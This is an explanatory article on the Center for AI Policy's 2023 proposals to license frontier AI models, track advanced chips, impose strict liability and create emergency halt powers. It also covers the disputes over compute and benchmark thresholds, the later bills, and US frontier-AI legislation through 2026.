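# The Center for AI Policy's 2023 proposals for regulating frontier AI

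## What the Center for AI Policy was and what it proposed in 2023

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that pressed the US Congress from 2023 to 2025 to regulate the most capable AI systems. Its founders thought that such systems might soon be able to cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and that the federal government could not foresee one or stop the people building the systems.

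In 2023 the Center for AI Policy proposed a new federal regulator and four measures. Licensing would require developers to get the regulator's permission before building or releasing a new frontier model. Hardware monitoring would let the regulator track who held the advanced chips that such models need. Strict liability would make developers pay for severe harms their models caused, even if no one could prove carelessness. Emergency powers would let the regulator order dangerous projects to stop immediately.

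The timing was favorable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a later report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that in 2023 safety was a top concern for many policymakers, and that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, openly argued for licensing powerful models.

### Founders, money and method

Jason Green-Lowe, who later ran CAIP, recalled in May 2025 that it started in June 2023 as four volunteers with no political experience. Thomas Larsen, a former technical AI safety researcher, was its first head. Larsen (2023) presented the group to the public on 28 August in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*, which listed Green-Lowe, a lawyer, as legislative director and Jakub Kraus, who had a background in computer science, as chief operating officer. CAIP revised the post before the end of October to add Olivia Jimenez as chief of staff.

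The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) got its first money from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, a fast-turnaround program with a budget of $5 million. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, the program's main funder was Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. CAIP later said on its website that it refused money from companies that design or build AI and kept its individual donors' names private. It still had an indirect link to the industry, because Tallinn had invested early in Anthropic, one of the companies CAIP wanted to regulate. A reader mentioned this investment in a comment under Green-Lowe's post, as a compliment to Tallinn.

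Other groups with similar worries were arriving in Washington at the same time. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several, most with links to effective altruism, a charitable movement that had made preventing AI catastrophe one of its priorities. Larsen thought that many organizations were developing ideas and building influence to use later. CAIP would write legislative text and lobby for it immediately, while Congress was paying attention. It chose 501(c)(4) tax status, which let it campaign for particular laws and candidates but meant that donors could not deduct their gifts.

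Green-Lowe's later account partly supports the reasoning. He wrote that in spring 2023, public warnings from computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had alarmed Congress, but the AI safety movement had no concrete policy to offer. But moving fast was also risky. Larsen wrote in the launch post that the project might do damage through political blunders or by polarizing the issue, and that some senior people in the field doubted it for such reasons.

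### Some technical vocabulary

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by running huge quantities of text through it on specialized chips and adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros.

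Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, which get more out of the same number of operations. Compute appeals to regulators because a developer knows the figure before training begins, whereas nobody can reliably predict the finished model's capabilities.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Meta's Llama 2 was the leading example in the summer of 2023. No authority can recall the copies once they are in circulation, which is why these models made it so hard for CAIP to define frontier AI. CAIP used the term for every model over which the regulator would have legal authority, including some it would not restrict.

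### The texts of 2023

CAIP never put its whole 2023 platform into one finished document. In the launch post of 28 August, Larsen said the group aimed to give the US government a "stop button for AI" and named all four instruments. He also said that CAIP would tell policymakers explicitly that extinction risk was its motive.

The launch post referred readers to CAIP's website, which had a page titled "Responsible AI Act". That page is now known mainly from the comments under the post, where one reader liked how short and direct it was and another asked who would write the safety standards it mentioned. Most of the argument in the comments was about CAIP's numerical criteria for frontier AI, which critics found far too broad. In August, Larsen wrote of legislation that CAIP had already "proposed", but the group did not publish a full bill until 2024, so the 2023 proposal was presumably an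 outline.

When the Center for AI Policy revised its launch post, it changed the tone. The revision replaced the "stop button" with capacity to "safeguard AI development", and extinction risk with catastrophic risk, one concern among a "diverse range" that CAIP would discuss with policymakers. It also dropped a passage saying governments would probably need to prevent unsafe AI development for several years. The summary kept licensing, hardware monitoring and strict liability but omitted the emergency power to shut down development. That power remained part of CAIP's platform, since Larsen asked for it again in October. The most likely explanation for the changes is that CAIP was learning how to talk to policymakers in Washington, though none of its texts gives a reason.

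Larsen (2023) gave the fullest statement of the reasoning in *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*, written for an online debate about pausing AI and published on 16 September. He said the essay was his personal opinion and that colleagues at CAIP might not share it, so it is good evidence of the executive director's views but weaker evidence of what the organization had agreed. He mentioned liability only once, in a sentence about CAIP's own bill. He devoted much more space to international control, including a body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that would set safety standards for member countries and fund several lines of safety research in parallel.

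On 18 October Larsen (2023) wrote again, this time for CAIP, to the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of experts that advises the president. The Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023), which published the text in November, explained that the committee's statutory topics include progress toward artificial general intelligence. Larsen recommended hardware controls that would begin with a registry of advanced chips, a federal office to license frontier models and pause dangerous projects in an emergency, and international cooperation. He left out liability. He said countries should agree to prevent smarter-than-human AI until adequate safety techniques exist, and the United States should use export controls to deny advanced chips to countries that would not cooperate.

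Six days later CAIP answered a proposal from the Senate. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had published a one-page framework for an AI law in September; the copy in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an archive of AI governance documents, bears the date 7 September. The senators wanted five things:

- a licensing regime under an independent oversight body
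- legal accountability for harms, through the oversight body and private lawsuits
- export controls and other limits on transfers of AI to adversary nations
- transparency about training data, limitations and safety
- protections for consumers and children

The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) also has five headings, but they differ from the framework's. Three come from the senators' licensing plank (licenses, safety practices, and monitoring of the AI landscape), and the other two cover liability and export controls. The paper leaves out transparency, consumer protection, and the senators' wish to include facial recognition and other high-risk uses. CAIP endorsed the parts of the framework that concerned catastrophe and added details of its own, including strict liability above $100 million in damage. It did not ask for a power to halt projects.

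| Text | Licensing | Chip monitoring | Liability | Emergency powers | International measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen, launch post, 28 August | Yes | Yes | Yes, strict | Yes | No |
| Center for AI Policy, revised launch post, by late October | Yes | Yes | Yes, strict | No | No |
| Larsen, personal essay, 16 September | Yes | Yes | In passing | Yes | Yes |
| Larsen, comment to the advisory committee, 18 October | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
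| Center for AI Policy, response to the senators, 24 October | Yes | Yes | Yes, strict above a threshold | No | Yes |

All of the proposals include licensing and chip monitoring. Whether they include liability and emergency powers depends on the audience, and each of the October documents omits one or the other.

### From risk to regulation

Larsen's September essay contains the argument that the rest of the platform depends on. With its conclusion spelled out, it runs:

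1. There is a significant chance that alignment is difficult, alignment being the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.
2. Until powerful aligned AI exists, the world has to prevent anyone from building systems capable of catastrophe.
3. There is a more than 20% chance that AI will be capable of causing a catastrophe by 2030.
4. So the government should start now to acquire visibility into AI development and brakes on it, before it needs to use them.

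On the difficulty of alignment, Larsen leaned on a sketch that Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, had posted on Twitter. As Larsen read it, the sketch put about 40% on AI safety being harder than the Apollo program, which took around a million person-years. Fewer than a thousand people were working on AI safety. One simplified tweet is thin support for a number, but the argument needs only a "significant chance", and the developers themselves conceded that much. In October Larsen quoted Altman to the effect that nobody knew how to align a superintelligence or was close to knowing. (There is a gap here. A system could help a terrorist build a biological weapon long before it was superintelligent, and Larsen accordingly treated misuse as a further danger alongside misalignment.)

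A serious alternative to preventing dangerous AI systems is to build aligned AI quickly and use it to find and stop rogue systems. Larsen objected that this plan assumes the defensive systems can be aligned. That objection is only as strong as the case that alignment is already hard for systems as capable as a defender would need. A commenter on the launch post raised a related worry that, if language models are among the safer ways to build AI agents, restricting them could take away useful help with computer security and leave less safe kinds of agents in their place.

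Anthropic already had a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied further development to safety measures. Larsen told the advisory committee that a law was still needed because some developers would never adopt such a policy, and the money to be made from continued scaling would weaken the policies of those that did.

The 20% figure is based mostly on trends. Larsen told the committee that the compute used to train advanced systems had grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year for a decade, or roughly 1.7 million in total. Large training runs cost $100 million, and some projects were planning $1 billion runs for 2024. In the September essay, he estimated that effective compute was growing tenfold each year. In his figures for a moratorium, developers' compute grew about fourfold each year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a dangerous system by a factor of about 2.5, which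 together give the tenfold growth. He expected another millionfold increase by 2030.

Trends of this kind can be measured, but the effect of a millionfold increase cannot, so Larsen relied on judgment when he suggested that another jump as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-4 might be enough. The experts he cited agree with him only loosely. Bengio was 90% confident of powerful AI in 5 to 20 years, a range that mostly falls after 2030, and Anthropic had spoken of a chance greater than 10% of broadly human-level systems within a decade. Both forecasts are compatible with Larsen's number, but neither establishes it. Some readers of the launch post rejected his view entirely, and one argued that language models could not become autonomous or pursue objectives without a new kind of architecture.

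As of late 2026, the evidence seems to favor the forecasts of fast progress over that objection. AI systems soon passed human level on tests of mathematics and programming, as Larsen had predicted to the committee, and agents built on language models now carry out long tasks by themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the US government intervened twice within five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models. It acted first on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, out of fear of cyberattacks, as TNW's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reported. In the same weeks, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published calls to regulate frontier AI. None of this settles whether a model can yet cause the kind of catastrophe Larsen meant, and the date he gave is still more than three years away.

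Larsen argued that a government that waits for an emergency will not know who is building what and will have no legal means of stopping them. To keep the government informed, he proposed a body to track and predict what models can do, watermarks that would let investigators trace an output to its model, and protection for whistleblowers. To let it stop developers in an emergency, he proposed licensing, chip tracking, emergency powers and tighter export controls. He was not asking the government to stop AI development in 2023. He said Congress could adopt the measures piecemeal, if necessary through an office inside an existing agency.

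He admitted that the plan works only if officials understand the danger in time and act competently. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on the essay, thought much of the disagreement was between people who expected a good regulator, and so liked the policy, and people who expected a bad one.

### After 2023

CAIP turned the platform into a full bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. Its website carried the bill in *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (Center for AI Policy, 2024), dated 11 March, although CAIP's index of policy texts gives the date as 9 April. On 29 April 2025, CAIP released a revision, the Responsible AI Act of 2025 (Center for AI Policy, 2025). The revision shares its name with the 2023 web page but is a different document. It relies more on private auditors and less on a federal bureaucracy, a change that Green-Lowe described as friendlier to Republicans.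 By then he was executive director, and only he and Kraus were still on the staff of the four people CAIP had named in 2023. In May 2025 he reported about $150,000 in cash against a minimum budget of $1.6 million a year, and major funders had turned the group down. CAIP ran out of money and ended most of its operations that year, keeping only a network of young volunteers and a free service for reviewing draft bills. In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a post-mortem published in September 2025, former staff member Tristan Williams blamed funders for setting the bar for advocacy too high. He also blamed CAIP itself, which had hired too quickly and lost two founding members early amid disagreement over its direction.

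## Licensing frontier models and the dispute over which ones to cover

Most of the early criticism of CAIP focused on licensing, largely because the definition that determined who would need a license was much broader than CAIP seems to have realized.

### How a license would work

CAIP wanted developers to apply before training a model as well as before releasing it. In his September essay, Larsen proposed a regulator with a mandate to keep American AI development below an agreed level of risk, and to prevent anyone from creating smarter-than-human AI until there was a strong technical argument that it was safe. The regulator could not fulfill that mandate by testing only finished models.

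The Center for AI Policy described what the regulator would examine in its October answer to the senators. It singled out three topics:

- **Technical safeguards.** Which engineering techniques make the model safer, how well do they work, and where do they fall short?
- **Information security.** Which parts of the model does the developer intend to share, with whom, and how will it keep everyone else out?
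- **Dangerous capabilities.** How could the model cause harm, how did the developer look for such harms, and how controllable is the model? Developers would submit analyses of its skill at writing malware, designing bioweapons, replicating autonomously and deceiving people.

Before training, there is no model to test, so the regulator would have to rely on forecasts of its capability. CAIP complained in the same paper that leading companies struggle to make such forecasts. The paper also gave no passing standard. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to the September essay, asked for at least one example of a rule, such as a ban on language models above 10^24 FLOP, because he found a plan that left so much to the regulator hard to evaluate.

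Larsen proposed a fast-track exemption for models that would meet the legal definition but are obviously harmless. Their developers could submit a short application instead of going through the regular process. He expected the vast majority of recommender systems, self-driving software, weather models and image classifiers to qualify. The regulator could also change which models need a license, since AI advances faster than Congress legislates.

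### Why the law needed a proxy

Larsen would have preferred to license models according to the harm they could do. But forecasts of that harm are unreliable, and even tests of a finished model miss some capabilities. His example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. People can discover a technique like this after a model's release and make the model more capable without retraining it.

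The law therefore has to use a proxy. Training compute is known early, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that it also correlates with capability and risk and that outsiders can verify it. The paper called compute an imperfect proxy and recommended it as an initial filter for deciding which models deserve further scrutiny. Larsen wanted to use compute together with parameter count, money spent on training, and predicted capabilities.

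Under the August version of CAIP's proposal, a model was covered if it exceeded the limit on any one criterion. This makes evasion harder, because a developer who stays under one limit may still exceed another. It also means that a single limit set too low can bring in thousands of models.

### The definition of August 2023

The complete list of criteria has not survived, but it can be partly reconstructed from comments under the Center for AI Policy's launch post. Larsen defended two of the limits there, and other remarks point to two more. One limit was a score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. Another was one trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of training data.

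The parameter limit is less certain. A critic complained about academic models with more than 80 billion parameters, while Larsen mentioned a "70B threshold" in a reply. Training cost was also a criterion, and the $10 million figure comes from a commenter who called that amount reasonable. If there was a compute limit in August, its value is lost. The thresholds CAIP recommended to the senators in October are also lost, because the list is missing from the stored copies of that paper.

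Llama 2 shows how the criteria worked. The largest version had 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Criterion | Limit in August 2023 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 70% | 68.9%, just under |
| Training data | 1 trillion tokens | 2 trillion, over |
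| Parameters | Probably 80 billion, possibly 70 billion | 70 billion, under or on the line |
| Training cost | Possibly $10 million | Not established |
| Training compute | Unknown | About 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP |

The Center for AI Policy deliberately set the MMLU limit just above Llama 2's score. Larsen explained that regulating weaker models would achieve little, since anyone who wanted one could download Llama 2 instead, but that stronger models were worth regulating because someone might plausibly develop them into something dangerous.

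But the token criterion covered Llama 2, including the 7-billion-parameter version, which Meta had trained on the same 2 trillion tokens with a tenth of the compute. When a commenter pointed this out, Larsen conceded that his reasoning had applied only to the benchmark. He had set the data limit lower because future algorithms would get more out of the same data.

That was a poor choice of proxy. Developers of small open models want them to be cheap to run, so they keep the parameter count low and make up for it with extra training data. As one critic noted, that would put most of the open-source ecosystem over the line. The same critic worried about image generators, and put Stable Diffusion within a factor of ten of the limit. (The critic's own figures, 2 billion captioned images at a little under 20 tokens each, come to about 40 billion tokens. That is a factor of 25 short, unless repeated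 passes over the data count.)

### What the critics said and what Larsen changed

CAIP initially claimed that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. One commenter responded by listing recent language models trained on at least a trillion tokens: Llama, MPT, Falcon, RedPajama, OpenLlama, Qwen and StarCoder. Another searched for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found 3,276 results. Most such models are made by fine-tuning, which means training a published model a little further for one's own purposes. The second commenter read the proposals as requiring a government review of every one of these models and allowing the government to withdraw any of them later.

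Larsen quickly made concessions. He removed the token criterion "for now", promised to exempt existing open-source models, and said that CAIP planned to move to a tiered system, in which the lower tiers would require reporting but not a license. He also narrowed the claim about developers to "a few technical labs" and "people working with their models", explaining that most AI work involves small systems such as image classifiers and weather models.

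The new wording was more accurate, but its last few words covered many people. A critic replied that the most popular Llama 2 weights alone had more than 500,000 downloads, and that about 2,000 of the year's 15,000 preprints in the main AI category concerned language models. The exemption for existing models would not help these people for long, since they would want to work with the next good open model. Larsen said explicitly that he wanted to stop open models from advancing past the current frontier, because he feared that if governments halted AI progress, someone might still reach general intelligence by building on the best open model available.

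Larsen kept the 70% limit. Commenters objected that it was roughly the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already exceeded it. Larsen agreed that probably no existing model was capable of catastrophe. He answered that the government would gain the power to say no at that limit, and that he had deliberately set it well below the point of danger. He added that the limit could be higher by the time a law passed.

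Even so, a test score is an awkward trigger for a license that a developer needs before training, because the score does not exist until afterwards. The score can also rise later. Under the August wording, a hobbyist whose fine-tuning lifts a model from 69% to 71% seems to have built a frontier model.

Some critics thought the regulator would do harm whichever models CAIP chose to cover. One argued that, with thousands of applications arriving, it could scrutinize each one and become a nuisance that everybody wanted to abolish, or it could approve them all without scrutiny. It might also do both, as the critic thought the Food and Drug Administration did. CAIP's answer was the fast track, which would work if officials could recognize a harmless language model as easily as a harmless weather model. That is doubtful, because Larsen's reason for using proxies was that nobody can determine a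 language model's capabilities from its specifications.

Another commenter expected the rules to lag the technology by six months in a national emergency and by years or decades otherwise. In that commenter's view, regulation might increase the danger if developers could use only approved safety techniques and the approvals were as out of date as those in medicine. Someone objected that regulators would hardly ban a safety technique. The reply was that they wouldn't need to, because a rule requiring approval for every training run above a certain size would also cover safety research at that size. There was a partial concession in the same thread that a rarely used stop button would not have this effect. That is a reason to prefer emergency powers to routine licensing, or at least to keep the licensed group small.

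Critics also worried about enforcement. One thought it would require universal surveillance, and another predicted that large companies would pay the fines and carry on while independent developers stopped work. Both objections have force against licensing fine-tuners, whose work needs little hardware, but are much weaker against licensing the largest training runs, which need thousands of specialized chips that a government can track.

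The legal objection came up only briefly. Asked for a precedent, a defender of the plan named drug and weapons regulation, and said that Congress's power over interstate commerce permits almost anything. The reply was that it does not permit prior restraint on speech, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking or publishing. American courts are very hostile to such requirements. The objection depends on whether training or publishing a model is speech, but nobody in the exchange argued that point. The objection looks stronger against a license to publish open weights, which resembles a license to publish software, than against a license for a company to run a huge computing cluster in private.

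One participant suspected that the dispute was a proxy for disagreement about whether AI might destroy humanity at all. That is probably much of the reason it was so heated. But, as someone replied, a flaw in a policy is real no matter who points it out, and the token criterion is a good example of such a flaw.

### The problem with any fixed line

A commenter showed that the problem would return even if CAIP used compute as its only criterion. If 10^27 FLOP is a dangerous amount with 2023 methods and algorithms become twice as efficient each year, they will be 2^10, or about 1,000, times as efficient after ten years. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve as much as one of 10^27 FLOP in 2023. Larsen estimated faster progress, a factor of about 2.5 a year, which would shorten the ten years to seven and a half.

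A legislator can set the threshold at 10^24 from the start and regulate many harmless models for years, or set it higher and lower it over time until it covers ordinary developers. The commenter thought CAIP should admit that its proposal would probably affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years. If dangerous AI becomes cheap to build, it is hard to see how a regulator could control it without also regulating most developers.

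Commenters suggested several fixes. One wanted a training-cost limit that fell each year. Another preferred to regulate any organization with more than $100 million to spend on computing for AI research, which would cover only the big laboratories. Another proposal was for an agency to set the limit each year as a percentage of the best current model's performance. This would keep the regulated group small, but older frontier models would no longer be regulated, however dangerous they were.

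By October the Center for AI Policy recommended that thresholds account for more efficient algorithms, and it pointed to the "effective compute" in Anthropic's scaling policy as one approach. This addresses the commenter's calculation but makes the threshold harder to verify. Anyone with access to the records can count operations, but effective compute also requires an estimate of how much methods have improved since last year. Developers will have better information than the regulator for making that estimate, and a reason to skew it.

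### Can the regulator be trusted?

If the definition changes every year, more depends on the competence of whoever changes it. Larsen acknowledged that the US government had a poor record with safety standards in other fields, though he cited car safety as a success. To guard against incompetence, he proposed bringing in experts from industry and universities, building on the work of the federal standards agency NIST, and updating the standards as the field changed.

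To guard against regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, he wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules and a "public interest" section inside the agency to point out dangers its leaders had neglected. Independent judges would rule on licenses, and the law would require a public report whenever the agency's head disagreed with them.

These precautions are sensible, but they did not satisfy the readers who distrusted the regulator most. One of them, tommcgrath, expected it to overrepresent large technology companies, effective altruists, or both, and so to squash open-source development. Stein-Perlman thought that even a regulator too close to the major laboratories would probably be better than none. Another reader, Larks, raised a problem that conflict-of-interest rules do not address, because it could arise without corruption. A regulator might adopt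 a political notion of safety, covering for instance what counts as "toxic" output, and then allow only ideologically compliant companies to run large models.

Specialists had similar doubts about all the proposals in circulation. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, which drew on workshops that the Georgetown University think tank helped run in summer 2023, concluded that none was "shovel-ready" and warned of regulatory capture by powerful incumbents.

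Stein-Perlman explained that how broad the definition should be depends on the quality of the regulator. A broad definition catches more dangerous models and does little harm if officials approve safe ones quickly, but if officials are slow or biased, every extra model it covers adds to the harm. CAIP's definition made sense for the regulator Larsen hoped for, but he could not guarantee that Congress would create such a regulator.

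### Narrower bills and higher thresholds

CAIP's later bills regulated far fewer developers. The 2024 model bill had the tiers that Larsen had promised. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* illustrates them with Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The bill would have required advance registration and basic benchmark tests for a model trained with that much compute. It required a full license application starting at 10^26 FLOP, about 120 times the compute of Llama 2 70B.

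Llama 3.1 came out only a year after Llama 2 and took 45 times as much compute, so a limit set just above the best open model of August 2023 would have been obsolete before Congress could act on it. CAIP complained that, as far as it could tell, Meta had tested only the version of Llama 3.1 with safety training, although researchers had stripped such training from Llama 2 for $200. The complaint suggests that CAIP wanted capability assessments to cover models without safety training as well.

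According to the Center for AI Policy, the 2025 bill went further, exempting narrow systems with limited applications and developers who spent less than $1 billion on training. Independent auditors would have to validate a frontier system before its developer could get a deployment permit. Private auditors may know more than civil servants, and using them spares the government from hiring a large technical staff. But if developers choose and pay the auditors, as companies usually do, the audit firms might be captured instead.

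Lawmakers elsewhere mostly chose compute thresholds. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* gives the European Union's threshold as 10^25 FLOP, and California's 2025 law uses 10^26. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had also used 10^26 for its reporting rules, alongside a definition by capability. That definition, which *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reproduces, required a model to meet three conditions: broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters, and high performance at seriously dangerous tasks. Requiring all three narrows coverage, unlike CAIP's rule that meeting any one condition was enough. An August 2026 blueprint from ARI, an advocacy group, also combines conditions, covering only developers with both a 10^26 FLOP model and $100 million in annual training spending.

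The commenter's calculation applies to all these numbers. At Larsen's rate of algorithmic progress, 10^26 FLOP in the summer of 2026 could achieve about as much as twelve times that compute in October 2023, so a law that keeps the same figure has in effect become less strict. The Institute for Law & AI told California officials in 2025 that thresholds would need updating, since they can come to cover models they shouldn't, miss models they should cover, or both. It also predicted that legislators would probably drop the updating mechanisms from the legislation if nobody championed them.

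Licensing did badly in legislatures. CSIS found that the strictest state approaches had failed to win support while more moderate ones became law. In 2026 the federal government began to control model releases without a licensing statute. The Center for American Progress argued that the steps the Trump administration took after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April amounted to a "de facto licensing regime", although no single step created one and the official framework was voluntary.

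On 23 July 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later substantial modification. Read literally, this definition could revive the 2023 dispute, because anyone who substantially modified an open-weight model above that threshold would also be working on a frontier model.

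*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three major federal proposals that existed by early December, none of which had become law. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that also contains a liability rule, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. It is the closest of the three to CAIP's license, though CAIP also wanted developers to get approval before training.

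## Monitoring chips and halting dangerous projects

CAIP's proposed power to halt AI projects depended on its plan to track hardware, because a regulator can stop only the projects it can find. Algorithms are easy to hide, but a frontier training run needs thousands of scarce, expensive chips. Larsen told the advisory committee in October 2023 that computing power was the ingredient developers found hard to get, and that building powerful AI without it was impractical. He had already argued in his September essay that nobody could build advanced AI in total secrecy if the regulator knew who owned the largest clusters (groups of chips connected to work as one machine).

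### The chip registry and export controls

The registry that Larsen described to the committee would record the location, owner, and use of advanced chips, and the size of the clusters they formed. Six days later, the Center for AI Policy said the government could keep the registry accurate by requiring everyone who traded in these chips to report transfers of ownership. The best training chips then cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and wealthy companies were buying them by the thousand.

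Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies, so ownership records alone would not show who was training a model. A transfer report would name the cloud company but not its customer, which makes the entry for use important. CAIP did not say how often owners would update that entry or who would check it. Neither October text defined an advanced chip or set a minimum number of chips below which owners would be exempt from the registry.

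Export control was the main tool abroad. In September Larsen asked the government to restrict chips like the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to stay within the 2022 US limits. The Commerce Department extended its controls to both chips the following month. CAIP also wanted more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces these controls, because BIS lacked the resources to stop smuggling to China. In January 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported that both chambers of Congress had passed a budget giving BIS at least $10 million specifically to enforce restrictions on advanced chips.

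### From a single order to a moratorium

Larsen set out the emergency powers most fully in the September essay:

1. A national emergency arises that involves a potentially catastrophic AI system.
2. The regulator orders the developer responsible to cease and desist, and quickly advises the President and Congress.
3. If the risk is great enough, the regulator starts a moratorium on developing, deploying and spreading potentially dangerous AI.
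4. The President confirms the moratorium, and "eventually" Congress does too.
5. The moratorium ideally lasts until there are strong arguments that AI systems are safe.

The wording of the trigger varied from text to text.

| Text | Trigger | Power | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post, 28 August | "a clear emergency" | Shut down frontier AI development | Not stated |
| Personal essay, 16 September | A national emergency with a potentially catastrophic system; "sufficient risk" for a moratorium | Order one developer to stop, then halt development more widely | Strong arguments for safety |
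| Comment to the committee, 18 October | "a clear national security emergency" | Pause dangerous projects | Safeguards are in place |
| Response to the senators, 24 October | None | None | Not applicable |

The words "clear" and "potentially" are in tension. Larsen thought forecasts and tests of AI capabilities were unreliable, so officials would rarely have clear evidence before a system did harm. Officials who had to wait for such evidence might act too late, but if suspicion were enough, they could halt almost any frontier project.

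None of the 2023 texts gave a standard of proof, set a deadline for the President or Congress to act, or mentioned court review. Without a deadline, a moratorium could presumably continue for as long as Congress failed to vote. American courts can usually review an agency's orders unless Congress provides otherwise, so developers would probably have kept that protection. A commenter under the Center for AI Policy's launch post asked whether bureaucrats, Congress, or anyone who could file a lawsuit would have the power to stop projects. The September essay gave that power first to the regulator but did not specify how anyone could revoke it.

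### A cap that has to keep falling

To explain how governments could prevent dangerous AI, Larsen drew a toy model with three curves. Two of them follow the trends behind his estimate of effective compute: the compute needed for a dangerous system, D, falls about 2.5 times a year, while the compute available to laboratories, L, grows about fourfold. After t years,

D(t) / L(t) = (D(0) / L(0)) / (2.5 × 4)^t = (D(0) / L(0)) / 10^t.

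The gap therefore shrinks tenfold each year. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous system initially requires 1,000 times the leading laboratory's compute.

| Year | Compute needed | Compute available | Needed ÷ available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 400 | 4 | 100 |
| 2 | 160 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| 4 | 26 | 256 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 0.01 |

A thousandfold margin lasts only three years. Two years later, an organization with a hundredth of the leader's compute could build the dangerous system.

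Larsen's third curve is a cap on the compute anyone may hold without monitoring. The cap has to stay below the compute needed for a dangerous system, so it must fall at least as fast, by a factor of about 100 (2.5^5) in five years and about 9,500 in ten. If it started at 10,000 chips of a given type, it would be about 100 chips after five years and one after ten. At $30,000 each, 100 chips cost $3 million, which many universities and start-ups could afford. Newer chips do more work, so the cap would allow even fewer of them.

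This is hard to reconcile with CAIP's assurance that its proposals would affect few developers. The assurance might hold for the first few years, or for longer if monitoring meant only an occasional form, since the owner of 100 registered chips would not need a license for every project. But during a moratorium, the government would have to make sure that none of these owners was training a dangerous model, and there would be more of them every year. Larsen acknowledged that the growing number of capable actors was a key challenge. He thought the world would have to use the time gained to work on safety, which implies that chip monitoring only works for a while.

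The model also neglects the difference between owning chips and using them. A cluster a quarter of the size can do the same training run in four times as long, so a limit on holdings works only if one assumes how long a run can last. People might also pool hardware in different places. In *RTFB*, a close reading of CAIP's 2024 bill, the blogger thezvi quoted Jules Robins, who worried that Google research had shown a way to train frontier models without gathering specialized chips together. Thezvi expected the method to remain too inefficient for dangerous models for some time, but agreed that losing the ability to monitor compute would make every option worse.

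### Why Larsen did not want a pause yet

In September 2023, Larsen wrote that he was not calling for a pause. He expected that a six-month pause would only delay training runs that companies had already scheduled, while they stockpiled chips and improved their algorithms. He thought a year-long pause might slow progress a little, but that capabilities would jump when it ended, because developers could immediately use their accumulated spare capacity, known as a compute overhang, to start much larger runs than before.

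He did favor a long pause that lasted until developers had robust safety measures, and wanted governments to build the capacity for one. (He also thought that progress would not fully catch up after a pause. AI companies raise money on the strength of their latest models, as OpenAI did after GPT-4, so fewer new models would mean less investment. That counts somewhat in favor of even a temporary pause.)

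One commenter on the essay, tlevin, thought the size of the jump depended on how much chip production responds to expected demand. If manufacturers had already fixed their output for the next 20 years, chips would pile up during a pause and the jump would be huge. But if a pause led Nvidia to cut its research budget and the chipmaker TSMC to shelve a factory or two, far fewer chips would be waiting at the end. The commenter had heard that the industry plans far ahead, but expected at least some reduction because so much of its future revenue depended on training large AI systems. A pause would reduce production less if companies bought most of their chips to run existing models for customers. They would keep buying during the pause, and could use some of those chips for training afterwards.

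According to tlevin, many people who worry about a jump in capabilities believe that safety research is most productive when AI is close to being dangerous, because researchers then have better AI tools and more relevant systems to study. A pause that gained years early on but shortened this final period could do more harm than good. But capabilities might jump to a level that was still safe, and lower than they would have reached without the pause.

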